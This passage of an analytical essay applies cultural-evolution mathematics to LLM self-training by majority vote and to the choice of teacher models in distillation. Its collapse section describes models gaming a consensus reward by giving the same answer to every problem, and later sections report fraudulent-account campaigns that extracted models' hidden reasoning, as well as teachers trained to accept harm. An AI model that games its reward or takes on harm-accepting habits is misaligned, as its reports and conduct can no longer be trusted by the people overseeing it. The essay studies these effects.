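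Now take a model that chooses between two answers and gives the correct one with probability p. A vote of three samples picks the correct answer if all three are correct, which has probability p³, or if exactly two are, which has probability 3p²(1 − p). Together these make 3p² − 2p³. The change from p is

3p² − 2p³ − p = p(−2p² + 3p − 1) = p(1 − p)(2p − 1),

which is Boyd and Richerson's formula with D = 1. An answer that the model gives 60% of the time wins 64.8% of such votes.

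Votes with more samples are even more conformist. The same answer wins about 73% of votes with nine samples and 98% with 101. No single value of D reproduces the curves for these larger votes, but they have the same turning point at one half.

With more than two possible answers, an answer can gain share even if it starts below one half. In a large vote, it only has to be more common than each of its rivals. A correct answer with a 30% share wins if seven wrong answers have 10% each, but one with a 40% share loses to a wrong answer with 45%. Small votes change the shares less. In a vote of three with ties broken at random, an answer gains share whenever its share exceeds the sum of the squares of all the shares. In the first example, that sum is 0.16, and the correct answer rises only from 30% to 34.2%.

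### Strong and weak questions

In an invented example of repeated voting, a model answers questions that each have two possible answers. It answers half of the questions correctly with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.3. In every round, a majority vote of three decides the training answers, and the next student reproduces the results of the vote exactly.

| Round | Strong half | Weak half | Mean accuracy |
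|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.800 | 0.300 | 0.550 |
| 1 | 0.896 | 0.216 | 0.556 |
| 2 | 0.970 | 0.120 | 0.545 |
| 3 | 0.997 | 0.040 | 0.518 |

In the first round the strong half gains 0.096 and the weak half loses 0.084, so the mean rises slightly. In the second round the strong half gains 0.074 and the weak half loses 0.096, so the mean falls. This happens because the conformist push is greatest at shares of about 0.79 and 0.21. The strong half starts just past the upper peak, so its gains shrink, while the weak half is still approaching the lower one, so its losses grow. After enough rounds the model gets every strong question right and every weak one wrong, for a mean of 0.5. The chance that two of its answers to the same question match rises from 63% to 74% and then 87% over the first two rounds, so a developer who tracked only agreement would think the model was steadily improving.

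Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate two reasons why a vote can be wrong. The model's true favourite, the answer that would win an unlimited vote, may be wrong, or the samples may happen to favour a different answer. For two answers and m samples, they show that the second event has a probability of at most

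e^(−2m(p − ½)²).

With 33 samples, the limit is about 0.3% for the strong questions in the example and 7% for the weak ones. More samples therefore remove errors caused by chance, but not those that occur because the most common answer is wrong. They can even do harm. With unlimited samples, the vote would take the example straight to a mean of 0.5, because it gets questions in the weak half right only through chance in the sampling.

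Wang and colleagues point out that you generally can't tell from the model's own answers which favourites are wrong, since a confident mistake looks like confident knowledge. Their training method deals only with sampling luck, by making more cautious updates where the vote is close. It matched or beat the strongest competing method in 24 of 30 combinations of model and test.

### Placing the vote in the Price equation

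The units are answers, and z is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. In the first round of the example, a correct answer has a cultural fitness of 0.896/0.8 = 1.12 on a strong question and 0.216/0.3 = 0.72 on a weak one. The selection term is +0.006, the sum of +0.048 from the strong half of the questions and −0.042 from the weak half. The transmission term is zero because the student reproduces the vote. In Sober's terms, this is selection *of* correct answers but not selection *for* them, because the vote favours common answers and correct answers spread only where they are already common.

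If the units are one teacher and one student, the same +0.006 counts entirely as transmission. In the two-level equation, it belongs to the middle term, which measures selection among a single teacher's outputs.

Assigning credit to a human conformist's teachers was difficult because the learner heard the singers in the minority but didn't follow them. Credit is easier to assign when the majority answer serves as a pseudo-label. A losing answer then contributes a vote but no training text, so a rule that counts training tokens gives it a fitness of zero. Credit is less clear when the vote determines a reward, because many reinforcement-learning algorithms also push the student away from the losing answers, as preference training does with rejected ones.

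### One model or several

A human conformist looks at what other people do, and those people have had different experiences. Samples from one model all come from the same weights. Taking a majority vote among them is more like one person doing a sum several times and trusting the most frequent result, which catches slips but not a misunderstanding.

Suppose three models each know the answers to 60% of a set of two-choice questions and always get the rest wrong. Voting among one model's repeated answers to a question changes nothing, because they never vary. Voting across the three models raises accuracy to 64.8% if the gaps in their knowledge are unrelated. If all three have the same gaps, accuracy stays at 60%. Models that learned from similar web pages, or from the same teacher, probably share many of their gaps, so voting across them may improve accuracy much less than voting across three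 independent models.

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) includes one such method, RLCCF, in its survey of reward methods. Each model answers a question several times, and RLCCF gives more weight to models that answer more consistently. Suppose one model answers "7" nine times out of ten and "5" once, while two others each answer "5" five times and scatter the rest among other answers. In a plain count, "5" wins by 11 votes to 9. RLCCF multiplies each model's votes by the size of its largest group of matching answers, so "7" gets 9 × 9 = 81 points, "5" gets 9 + 25 + 25 = 59, and the most consistent model outvotes the other two. People who behaved this way would be deferring to whoever seemed surest, which is no longer conformity in Boyd and Richerson's sense.

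A compromise that takes less compute is to ask one model the same question in different words. *Co-rewarding* (2025) compared this with ordinary majority voting on the original questions, on the rephrased ones and on both together. It typically did better than all three, which suggests that comparing answers across wordings helped, not just the extra text. But both sets of answers still come from one model, so if it misunderstands both wordings in the same way, the same wrong answer will win both votes.

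### Early gains

Huang, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*, ran one round of pseudo-labelling with PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. The model wrote 32 attempts at each training question, and the researchers fine-tuned it on every attempt that reached the most common answer. On new questions from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, the accuracy of a single attempt rose from 56.5% to 73.5%. The model had reached 74.4% by voting before fine-tuning, so the assumption that a student reproduces the vote was nearly true here. Voting with the fine-tuned model gave 82.1%.

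Their data had few questions like the weak half of the example. Wrong winning answers usually had fewer attempts behind them than correct ones. Keeping every attempt that agreed with the winner therefore gave more weight to questions on which more attempts agreed, which reduced the share of wrong labels. The same imbalance lets easy questions dominate the training data in rejection sampling.

Huang and colleagues also fine-tuned smaller models on the large model's winning attempts, which is distillation in the ordinary sense. On GSM8K, the 8-billion-parameter PaLM improved from 5.0% to 33.4%, and the 62-billion-parameter PaLM improved from 29.7% to 57.4%.

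Three years later, *TTRL* (test-time reinforcement learning; Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used the vote as a reward and trained models on the test questions without their answers. At each step the model wrote 64 attempts per question for the vote and learned from 32 of them. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, improved from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on the easier MATH-500. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, its score fell from 29.1% to 27.7%, although five other models improved.

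The result on AIME 2024 is surprising because only 37% of the winning answers were correct at the start. Zuo and colleagues attribute it to "lucky hits", in which the winning answer is wrong but a different wrong answer still correctly scores zero. The model's answers were so scattered that 92% of the rewards were right.

That figure is less reassuring than it sounds. Suppose that, out of 100 attempts at a question, 17 give the winning wrong answer, 10 give the correct one, and 73 give other wrong answers. Then 73% of the rewards are right, because those 73 attempts correctly score 0, but the 17 attempts that score 1 are all wrong and the 10 correct ones also score 0. Lucky hits may limit the damage from a wrong vote, but they can't teach the model the right answer to that question.

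### Why longer training collapses

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) tested how long such gains last in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with votes over 32 attempts on three collections of mathematics problems, and measured its accuracy on competition problems outside the training data. At its peak, the model was about twice as accurate as before training. It matched training with real answers on two of the collections. On the third, a harder set of 17,398 problems called DAPO, it reached 75% of what training with real answers achieved.

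On DAPO, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply, while the model's agreement with itself rose sharply. By the end it was writing near-random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. A model that always gives the same answer always matches the majority, so it earns the highest possible reward. *Co-rewarding* includes a similar case, in which a model reasoned correctly and then gave "0" as its final answer, apparently because doing so produced consensus.

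The two-group example can't produce this failure, because each of its questions follows its own vote and the strong half ends up entirely correct. The failure must therefore depend on some connection between questions. He et al. found a clue when they trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base for 600 steps on random subsets of DAPO. Training was stable with 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more, and repeated runs with 32 and 512 problems gave the same results. Tuning delayed the collapse on the full collection, but even the most stable settings failed after about 1,000 steps.

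Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, bases an explanation on the conformist formula. For two answers and votes of three, a basic reinforcement-learning algorithm has an average update of exactly p(1 − p)(2p − 1) to the log odds, log(p/(1 − p)), not to the share p. Converting this into a change in the share multiplies it by another p(1 − p), so training with a reward has the same direction and turning point as conformist learning but slows down more as the model becomes certain.

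Ding then lets the questions share a parameter, such as a general leaning towards one answer. While most questions are undecided, with shares between about 0.21 and 0.79, a small common push in one direction grows, because each vote it changes adds to it. Meanwhile, training also moves each question towards its own answer, which eventually makes the question resistant to the push. Adding questions slows this second process, since each one gets a smaller part of the training, but the common push grows as fast as before. Above some number of questions, the push brings them all to the same answer.

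In one set of simulations the critical number was about 536. Its closeness to He and colleagues' threshold means little, because the number depends on how strongly the questions are connected, which Ding chose. A test on a small neural network is better evidence. The network learned to decide which half of a six-digit sequence had the larger sum. A version in which no parameter could shift all answers the same way never collapsed, and adding such a parameter back made the collapse return. But predictions made from the network before training agreed with the outcome in only 71% of cases, and collapses were more frequent than predicted.

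Some remedies interrupt the feedback. Shafayat and colleagues found that they could decide when to stop training by using a small validation set with real answers, 1% of DAPO. They also took all the votes from the original model before training and never updated them. This kept training stable and worked about as well as voting again at each step, so most of the benefit seems to come from the first vote. Training on the easiest third of the problems, chosen by the size of the majority, also delayed the collapse. In the example, this would remove most of the weak half.

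### Learning or sharpening?

He and colleagues argue that this kind of training strengthens the model's existing preferences. They prove that if the winning answer to a question stays the same and every step makes it more likely, its probability approaches 1. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) has a similar result, which holds whether the favoured answer is right or wrong. He and colleagues also trained a model on 25 problems, one at a time, with a related reward for confidence in place of the vote. Training changed whether the model's top answer was correct in only three cases. If training only reinforced the answers the model already favoured, accuracy on the training questions could never exceed that of the original model's vote.

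In Zuo and colleagues' experiments, a small Qwen model's average accuracy on AMC, another mathematics competition, rose to more than 20 points above the accuracy of its original majority vote. The accuracy of its votes rose as well. In a study by He and colleagues, the researchers picked 32 problems on which the original model's vote was almost always wrong and trained the model on those wrong answers. The model still got better at other competition problems.

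The two explanations are compatible if training reinforces general habits as well as particular answers. All questions share the same weights, so training on a wrong answer can still strengthen a useful habit. Some of these habits may have little to do with mathematics, such as finishing within the token limit. Zuo and colleagues cut off attempts at 3,072 tokens. On the easiest MATH-500 problems, a small model averaged 2,339 tokens before training and 624 afterwards, while its accuracy rose from 25.9% to 71.2%. An average so close to the limit suggests that many of the original attempts were cut off, and part of the gain may come from learning to finish. Finishing more often is a real improvement for users, but it doesn't show that the model can solve problems it couldn't solve before.

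Allowing several attempts tests that better. Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving Language Models without Labels*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base with TTRL on MATH-500 and tested it on the same problems. Its single-attempt accuracy rose from 67.4% to 79.3%, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 16 attempts fell from 89.6% to 83.2%. The model became more reliable on problems it could often solve and lost some that it could solve only occasionally, much as the weak half does in the example.

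Zhou and colleagues tried to keep the vote without losing the rarer solutions. Their method, EVOL-RL, always scores an attempt that agrees with the majority above one that doesn't. Within each group, it gives a higher score to reasoning that differs from the other attempts. The method therefore combines a conformist bias for answers with a novelty bias for reasoning. It also adds a bonus for varied wording and lets rare successes have more effect.

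They trained on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 and tested on those of AIME 2025:

| Qwen3-4B-Base on AIME 2025 | Single attempt | At least once in 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.5% | 30.0% |
| After TTRL | 4.6% | 18.5% |
| After EVOL-RL | 17.1% | 42.0% |

The bonus for varied wording contributed more to this difference than the novelty score did. Without the bonus the model reached only 6.6% and 27.8%, but without the novelty score it still reached 15.9% and 37.4%. Novelty mattered more in training on MATH-500. In that experiment Zhou and colleagues also measured how often at least one attempt was right when the majority was wrong. Between steps 40 and 105 this share fell from 45.1% to 38.3% under TTRL and rose from 45.3% to 55.5% under EVOL-RL. A correct minority answer still loses the vote, but it remains available if later training changes the majority.

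How much a model gains depends heavily on its prior knowledge. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that 30 steps of TTRL raised a Qwen model's score by 16.3 points on MATH-500 but by only 3.0 on SynLogic, a set of logic puzzles where it started at 2.2%. *Learning on the Job* (2025) likewise found large gains in mathematics and smaller ones on GPQA.

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, studied training with scarce data, with wrong labels, and with rewards that a model derives from its own outputs. Qwen models, which had seen a great deal of mathematics and science in pretraining, improved on new problems in those subjects, while Llama models mostly didn't. The Llama models' outputs were more varied, so variety alone doesn't explain why such training works. They lacked reasoning that supported their final answers. After further pretraining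 on mathematics and fine-tuning on explicit reasoning, a small Llama model improved in all three settings.

Outside evidence can also correct the vote directly. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) describes T³RL, which adds verification by software tools to stop frequent wrong answers from reinforcing themselves. If a tool can show that the most common answer is wrong, a correct minority answer can win, and selection then acts on correctness as well as frequency.

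## Choosing the highest-ranked model as teacher

Developers have to choose a teacher model before they can filter its answers or count its votes. A ranking makes the choice easier, and the kind of bias involved depends on what the ranking measures. Developers who pick a model because other developers admire it show prestige bias. Those who pick it for its test scores show success bias, a tendency to copy whoever performs best, regardless of fame. Price, licence and access can also determine the choice, but have little to do with either bias.

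The reasons are hard to separate in practice. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, released in early 2025, became the most liked model on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and data. Hugging Face's *One Year Since the “DeepSeek Moment”* attributes R1's importance more to DeepSeek sharing the model's reasoning and training methods than to the model's strength. A developer who trained a student on R1's answers that year may have admired R1, trusted its scores, or wanted the written-out reasoning that other companies hid.

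Licences matter because some companies forbid customers to train competing models on their models' outputs. NVIDIA's documentation for one of its models mentions using permissively licensed open models, such as GPT-OSS-120B, to write step-by-step reasoning. OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many companies' models, publishes a list of *AI Models That Allow Distillation and Training*. The list ranks models by how much text they processed in the past week, which OpenRouter warns is a measure of adoption, not quality. A developer who chose the top model from that list would be choosing by popularity, which is closer to conformist learning than to copying a model because it is admired.

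The selection term is the same whatever the motive, but the motive affects which teacher developers choose next. If a little-known model got the best scores, developers with a success bias would switch to it, while those with a prestige bias would wait until it was famous.

### Henrich's model of copying the best

Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, used the Price equation to model a population in which everyone copies the most skilled person. A typical learner ends up less skilled than that person by an amount α, because the skill is hard to learn. But learners vary by an amount β, and a few happen to surpass the person they copied. Henrich represents their results with a Gumbel distribution, a bell curve with a longer upper tail and a mean 0.577β above its peak.

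In a population of N people with this distribution, the best is on average β ln N above the mean. Only that person has learners, so the selection term is the whole of that gap, β ln N. The transmission term is the average difference between the learners and the person they copied, −α + 0.577β. Together they give

change in mean skill = −α + β(0.577 + ln N).

With α = 7 and β = 1, the transmission term is always −6.42, and the outcome depends on the size of the population:

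| People (N) | Selection | Transmission | Change per generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | +4.61 | −6.42 | −1.82 |
| 616 | +6.42 | −6.42 | 0 |
| 4,000 | +8.29 | −6.42 | +1.87 |

Only about one learner in 1,100 does better than the teacher, so a small population may go for generations without producing such a learner. More variation in learners' results lets a smaller population maintain the skill, because the next generation copies the best result and ignores the rest. If β were 2 instead of 1, about 19 people would be enough.

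Henrich built the model to explain why Tasmanians lost tools that their ancestors had made. Rising seas cut Tasmania off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago, leaving Tasmanians with far fewer people to learn from. Bone tools became rarer and disappeared about 3,500 years ago, while stone tools slightly improved. The model allows for both changes because harder skills need a larger population to sustain them. In the example, raising α from 7 to 8 raises the population threshold from 616 to about 1,670, so a population of 1,000 would get better at the easier skill and lose the harder one. Some archaeologists have argued that some of the losses were sensible responses to a cold maritime climate. Henrich replies that the people of Tierra del Fuego, who lived in a similar climate but kept some contact with the mainland, had bows, nets, sewn canoes and bone tools.

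### A few laboratories choose for everyone

In Henrich's model, N is both the number of people to choose from and the number of learners whose luck might produce the next expert. In distillation these numbers can differ greatly. A laboratory might compare a dozen possible teachers but train only one student, which then becomes the only teacher of the next. From then on, N is 1 and ln N is zero, so only transmission is left. If the laboratory instead trained 20 students and kept the best, selection would add about 3β per generation, at 20 times the training cost. Developers elsewhere may train thousands of students on the same famous model's answers, but these add to selection only if somebody tests them and uses the best as teachers.

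Henrich also assumes that learners usually fall short of their teachers. This seems reasonable for canoe building, where most of the easy improvements were made long ago, but a student model may be larger than its teacher or have had better pretraining. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) found that teachers with fewer parameters or less training than the student could still improve the student during pretraining. When students outdo their teachers on average, the transmission term is positive and skill can rise even with N = 1.

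The most problematic assumption is that α is the same whichever teacher is best. If stronger teachers are harder to copy, choosing the strongest makes the transmission term worse, which is the induced bias described earlier.

### When the strongest model teaches badly

The idea that strong models can be poor teachers isn't new. A 2024 paper is titled *Stronger Models are Not Stronger Teachers*, and in older work on image classifiers, stopping a teacher's training early could improve its student.

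In *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026) had 11 teacher models each answer 5,000 mathematics problems. They trained five base models, the students, on each teacher's answers and tested all 55 combinations on four sets of mathematics problems. The table gives the scores for five of the teachers and three of the students.

| Teacher | Teacher's score | Qwen-3-14B student | Qwen-2.5-7B student | Qwen-2.5-3B student |
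|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-30B-Thinking | 92.3 | 77.2 | 50.0 | 31.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.1 | 77.1 | 47.3 | 29.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.3 | 66.7 | 40.7 | 22.9 |
| QwQ-32B | 85.2 | 77.4 | 52.0 | 33.0 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 82.5 | 74.6 | 52.0 | 34.2 |

DeepSeek-R1 was nearly the best teacher for the largest student, but the smallest student scored 4.6 points lower with it than with Qwen-3-8B, which has about an eightieth as many parameters. Every student scored below its teacher, as Henrich would expect, but the gap ranged from 2 to 73 points.

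Yang and colleagues report enough scores to apply the Price equation, though they don't use it themselves. For the Qwen-2.5-7B student, the 11 teachers average 84.3, so choosing only the strongest gives a selection term of +8.0. The student falls 37.7 points short of its teacher on average, but 42.3 points short of the strongest one, so the induced bias is −4.6. More than half of the advantage is therefore lost in transmission. The student scores 50.0 with the strongest teacher, compared with an average of 46.6 across all the teachers and 52.0 with the teacher that suits it best.

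The ranking is therefore of some use, since the top-scoring teacher came within about 3 points of the best choice for all five students. But the second-ranked teacher, Qwen-3-235B-Thinking, fell 5.6 to 8.5 points short of the best choice, and a developer could not have predicted this difference from the ranking. Model family may partly explain which teachers worked best, since four of the students were Qwen models and did best with Qwen teachers. The fifth student, a Llama model, also did best with a Qwen teacher, although DeepSeek-R1 was only 0.1 points behind.

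Yang and colleagues looked for a way to identify poor teachers before training, using the student's predictions on each teacher's text. They divide the average rank of the teacher's tokens in those predictions by the tokens' average surprisal, which is the negative log of the probability the student gives them. A low ratio means that the student gives the tokens low probability but still ranks them near the top. Of two weak teachers, GPT-OSS-20B produced text that was too unfamiliar to the student by this measure, while Magistral-Small produced familiar text that taught it little. Across the five students, the ratio's rank correlation with results after training averaged 0.86, with the sign reversed so that lower ratios count as better.

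A bad choice of teacher can do more damage in on-policy distillation, where the teacher scores text that the student writes. Ma (2026), in *Proximity over Strength in On-Policy Distillation*, started with a Qwen model that averaged 7.10 out of 100 on 172 programming problems. Two of the three possible teachers were much stronger, scoring 34.99 and 30.42. The third, a copy of the student that Ma had trained further with reinforcement learning, scored only 14.65. After ten updates, students of this weakest teacher averaged 13.55, while students of either strong teacher scored below 4. The strong teachers' students had almost stopped reasoning, and their median output length fell from around 60,000 tokens to about 1,500 during training.

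Ma suggests ranking teachers by the average log probability they give to the student's own reasoning. This ranking would have picked the right teacher for programming, though Ma noticed this only afterwards. Ma then predicted the result of a similar comparison in mathematics, where a student that began at 47.4% reached 55.2% with its own descendant as teacher and 48.2% with a stronger 32-billion-parameter model. But the better teacher in both cases was a descendant of the student, so the experiments can't separate the effect of closeness from that of shared ancestry. The mathematics teacher had also already been trained on the problems used for distillation. Training the programming teacher took about 747 million tokens, compared with 35 million for a student.

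A teacher's closeness to the student isn't enough either. In *Curriculum Learning-Guided Progressive Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher was closer to the student on easy mathematics problems than a 3-billion-parameter teacher, but it had less knowledge and produced a worse student. The 3-billion teacher was best for easy problems, and a 7-billion teacher was best for hard ones. The best teacher can also depend on the stage of training. For *Ministral 3* (2026), Mistral found that its Small model was a better teacher than its much stronger Medium model during pretraining, but that the students benefited from a newer Medium model in post-training. A single ranking of teachers, whatever it measures, can't reproduce results like these.

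### Habits that travel with capability

Developers who choose a teacher for its capability get the rest of its behaviour as well. Let k be a teacher's capability and suppose that cultural fitness depends on nothing else. If fitness rises in a straight line with k, the selection term for any other trait z is

cov(c, z) = (slope of c on k) × cov(k, z).

Henrich derives the same kind of expression for hunters. If people copy whoever brings home the most meat, arrow length changes according to its covariance with success. Arrows therefore get longer if successful hunters happen to have long ones, even if the extra length doesn't help them hunt.

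Three hypothetical teachers score 50, 60 and 70 on a test and end 20%, 30% and 40% of their answers, respectively, with an offer of further help. Developers choose teachers by score alone, giving them fitnesses of 0.5, 1 and 1.5, so fitness rises by 0.05 per point. The covariance of score and habit is 66.7, and multiplying it by 0.05 gives a selection term of +3.3 percentage points. Offers of help therefore rise from 30% to 33.3% of answers, although no developer chose a teacher for this habit. If every developer copied the top model, they would rise to 40%.

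The formula can mislead when fitness doesn't follow a straight line. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 7* puts a threshold at GPT-4, describing earlier models as too unreliable to write or supervise post-training data. A model just below such a threshold may have no students at all. Suppose everybody copies the top model, but the top and middle teachers' rates are swapped, so that the middle one offers help 40% of the time and the top one 30%. The formula predicts a rise of 5 points, but the true change is zero because the top model's rate equals the average.

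An irrelevant habit's covariance with capability would probably be close to zero across thousands of teachers, but it is unlikely to be zero across three or four leading models. The next generation is therefore likely to pick up some of the winner's quirks by accident. Soubki and colleagues studied this effect, trait hitchhiking, among the outputs of one model, whereas here it occurs among teachers.

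Choosing teachers by closeness to the student instead would favour traits that correlate with closeness, presumably including the student's existing habits. It would not protect against a bad teacher. *Compatibility Matters* (2026) notes that a compatible teacher may have learned undesirable aims in its own later training, and the student would follow it. Choosing the most confident teacher has a similar weakness, since that teacher may be confidently wrong.

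### Which models have been teachers

Two well-known early training sets came from OpenAI's models. *PLLuM* (2025), a report on Polish language models, lists Alpaca, with 52,000 examples from text-davinci-003, and UltraChat, with more than 1.5 million ChatGPT dialogues. Newer sets are harder to trace because developers build them from one another. According to *OpenDataArena* (2025), most new open sets rework existing ones or distil stronger teachers. *Tracing the Roots* (2026) follows the ancestry of 83 popular sets, but there seems to be no published count of how much text each teacher contributed, which we would need to calculate cultural fitness.

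Some small projects choose the newest flagship models as teachers. In November 2025 a group called TeichAI was sharing sets of about 1,000 examples from GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, with the teacher's name in the title of each set. The names may attract users, but they are also useful labels.

Large laboratories often choose teachers without using public rankings. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) surveyed that year's technical reports and found that the teachers in on-policy distillation are usually specialists made from the student's own base model, and no bigger than the student. GLM-5's developers use an earlier checkpoint as the teacher to restore abilities that later training damaged. Cursor's Composer 2.5 learns from itself, with a hint added to the prompt when it acts as the teacher.

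But laboratories also accuse competitors of copying leading models on a large scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributes over 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The requests concentrated on coding, tool use and multi-step reasoning, which Anthropic considers Claude's most distinctive capabilities. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. MiniMax was probably relying on published scores, quick tests or Anthropic's reputation, since it hardly had time to train students on the new model and compare them.

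OpenAI made similar accusations against DeepSeek in a February memo to US lawmakers, as The Deep View reported in *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026). In September, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described attempts since July to extract model reasoning that it hides from users. OpenAI linked part of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot but offered no hard evidence, as Johnson (2026) noted in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*.

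The NSA, CISA and FBI's joint advisory (2026) on distillation by Chinese companies has the longest published list of alleged teachers. It includes flagship models, but also small, cheap ones such as GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. Rank alone wouldn't explain the choice of these smaller models, but price or speed might. The list names GPT-5 among the sources for DeepSeek's R1 and V3, but R1 came out months before GPT-5, so only a later version could have learned from it. The number of requests to a model also doesn't show how much of its text the companies used for training.

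The agencies also allege that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, the model whose mathematics and science answers NVIDIA used to train Super. If that is true, Claude is an ancestor of Super even if NVIDIA never trained Super on Claude's answers.

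## Measuring how closely students resemble their teachers

Knowing that one model descends from another doesn't tell us how much of the ancestor's behaviour came through. Animal breeders ask the same question about wool and milk, and they answer it with a number called heritability. Suppose a flock of sheep averages 4 kg of wool, and a farmer breeds only from animals that average 5 kg. If the lambs grow up to average 4.4 kg, they have kept 0.4 kg of their parents' 1 kg advantage, so the heritability is 0.4. The breeder's equation generalizes this:

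response = heritability × selection.

Selection here means how far the chosen parents' average exceeds the whole flock's, which is the selection term S of the Price equation. The response is the change in the flock's average from one generation to the next.

Breeders can also estimate heritability without selecting any animals. They plot each family as a point, with the average of the two parents along the bottom and the average of the offspring up the side, and fit a straight line. A slope of 0.4 means that parents with 1 kg more wool than other parents have offspring with 0.4 kg more. Geneticists originally valued this slope as an estimate of the share of a trait's variation that comes from the separate, additive effects of genes. Heywood (2005), in *An Exact Form of the Breeder's Equation*, argued that the genetic share is better seen as an approximation to the slope. This view suits distillation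 because we can fit a slope to teachers and students even though they have no genes.

### The resemblance slope

The resemblance slope, b, is how far a student's trait rises, on average, for each unit rise in its teacher's trait. If every teacher counts once,

b = cov(z, z′) / var(z).

In the three-teacher example used to introduce the Price equation, the differences between students are 0.75 times the differences between their teachers, so the slope b is 0.75. The slope doesn't depend on levels, so b would be 1 if every student flattered exactly 0.1 more than its teacher.

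To bring b into the Price equation, we can start from the form used in *A generalised approach to the study and understanding of adaptive evolution*, where the covariance contains the students' trait and not the teachers':

change in mean = cov(c, z′) + E(Δz).

This only regroups the earlier terms, since cov(c, z) and the induced bias, cov(c, Δz), add up to cov(c, z′). Next, we describe each teacher's students by their position relative to the fitted line:

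z′ = a + bz + e.

Here a is the height of the line at z = 0, and the residual e is how far the students lie above or below the line. The constant a has no covariance with c, so cov(c, z′) equals b cov(c, z) + cov(c, e). That gives

change in mean = bS + cov(c, e) + E(Δz).

In the three-teacher example, bS is 0.75 × (−0.06) = −0.045. The residuals are zero because the three points lie exactly on a line, and E(Δz) is +0.05, so the total is +0.005, as before. The induced bias of 0.015 equals (b − 1)S and arose only because the students differed less from one another than their teachers did.

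Lundberg (2013) writes Heywood's result in these three terms, although Heywood's full version has five. Heywood prefers to fit the line after selection, which for models would mean weighting each teacher by its number of students. The unweighted line is more convenient for experiments where every teacher has one student.

### When the breeder's equation holds

The equation reduces to the breeder's equation, with b as the heritability, when the last two terms are zero.

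E(Δz) is zero if students match their teachers on average, counting each teacher once. It is not zero if the base model pushes every student in the same direction. Environmental change can similarly push animals' offspring in one direction away from their parents. *Different mechanisms underpin the decline in growth of anchovies and sardines*, a study of fish in the Bay of Biscay, therefore adds a term for environmental change to the product of heritability and selection.

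The other term, cov(c, e), is zero if popular teachers' students are on average no further above or below the line than other students. In an invented example, two teachers score 0.2 for flattery and two score 0.6. One teacher in each pair writes warm answers and the other writes cool ones. Developers like warmth, so the warm teachers get three times as many students. Warm answers make students score 0.05 higher than their teacher, and cool answers make them score 0.05 lower. Then b is 1, and both S and E(Δz) are zero, so the breeder's equation predicts no change. But average flattery rises from 0.40 to 0.425, entirely because of cov(c, e). Heywood calls this term a "spurious response to selection".

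Morrissey, Kruuk and Wilson, in *The danger of applying the breeder's equation in observational studies*, warn that the equation assumes the trait isn't correlated with other traits that affect fitness. Well-fed animals, for example, may be larger and have more young without passing on the extra size. *The ‘algebra of evolution’*, a study of body mass in wild birds, finds such assumptions more plausible for artificial selection, where the breeder's choice causes the differences in fitness. Developers who choose teachers resemble breeders in this respect, but if they choose for capability or price, they aren't selecting for flattery itself, and the assumption is as doubtful as it is for wild birds.

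A straight line also may not fit. Houchmandzadeh (2013), in *An Alternative to the Breeder's and Lande's Equations*, notes that the breeder's equation depends heavily on a bell-shaped distribution of the parents' genetic values, which nobody can observe. With only a handful of teacher models, there is even less reason to expect a straight line.

### Teachers that accept or avoid harm

Tang and Yen's experiments, which showed earlier why control students matter, also provide enough numbers to estimate b. They trained their teachers on 22 short scenarios, each of which stops at a decision and has two possible endings. In one, a change carries a two percent chance of injury, and the speaker either delays it until the risk is gone or treats two percent as low enough to go ahead. The harm-accepting teacher learned one set of endings and the harm-avoiding teacher learned the other. During training,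 Tang and Yen pushed each model's internal activity towards the ending it was supposed to reject, so the model had to learn its preference despite that push.

In a pilot, Tang and Yen used statements for the model to agree or disagree with. A control model trained on unrelated statements showed 59% to 68% of the same shift, so most of the change came from the format. The final design therefore includes a control teacher with 22 harmless preferences, such as metres over feet. This teacher's willingness to accept harm didn't change significantly.

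The teachers answered science and mathematics questions from a pool of 16,364. Tang and Yen kept only questions that every version of the teacher answered correctly at least once, and trained students from three model families on the correct answers. They measured harm avoidance as the share of workplace dilemmas in which a model gives up an operational goal to avoid a stated risk to people. They also repeated the experiment with teachers made from Mistral-Small-3.2-24B. In each pair of rates below, the harm-accepting version comes first.

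| | Qwen3-32B teachers | b | Mistral teachers | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers' own rates | 0.249, 0.563 | | 0.212, 0.480 | |
| Qwen2.5-7B students | 0.310, 0.587 | 0.88 | 0.308, 0.443 | 0.51 |
| Granite-4.1-8B students | 0.281, 0.515 | 0.75 | 0.303, 0.307 | 0.01 |
| Ministral-8B students | 0.189, 0.342 | 0.48 | 0.104, 0.164 | 0.22 |

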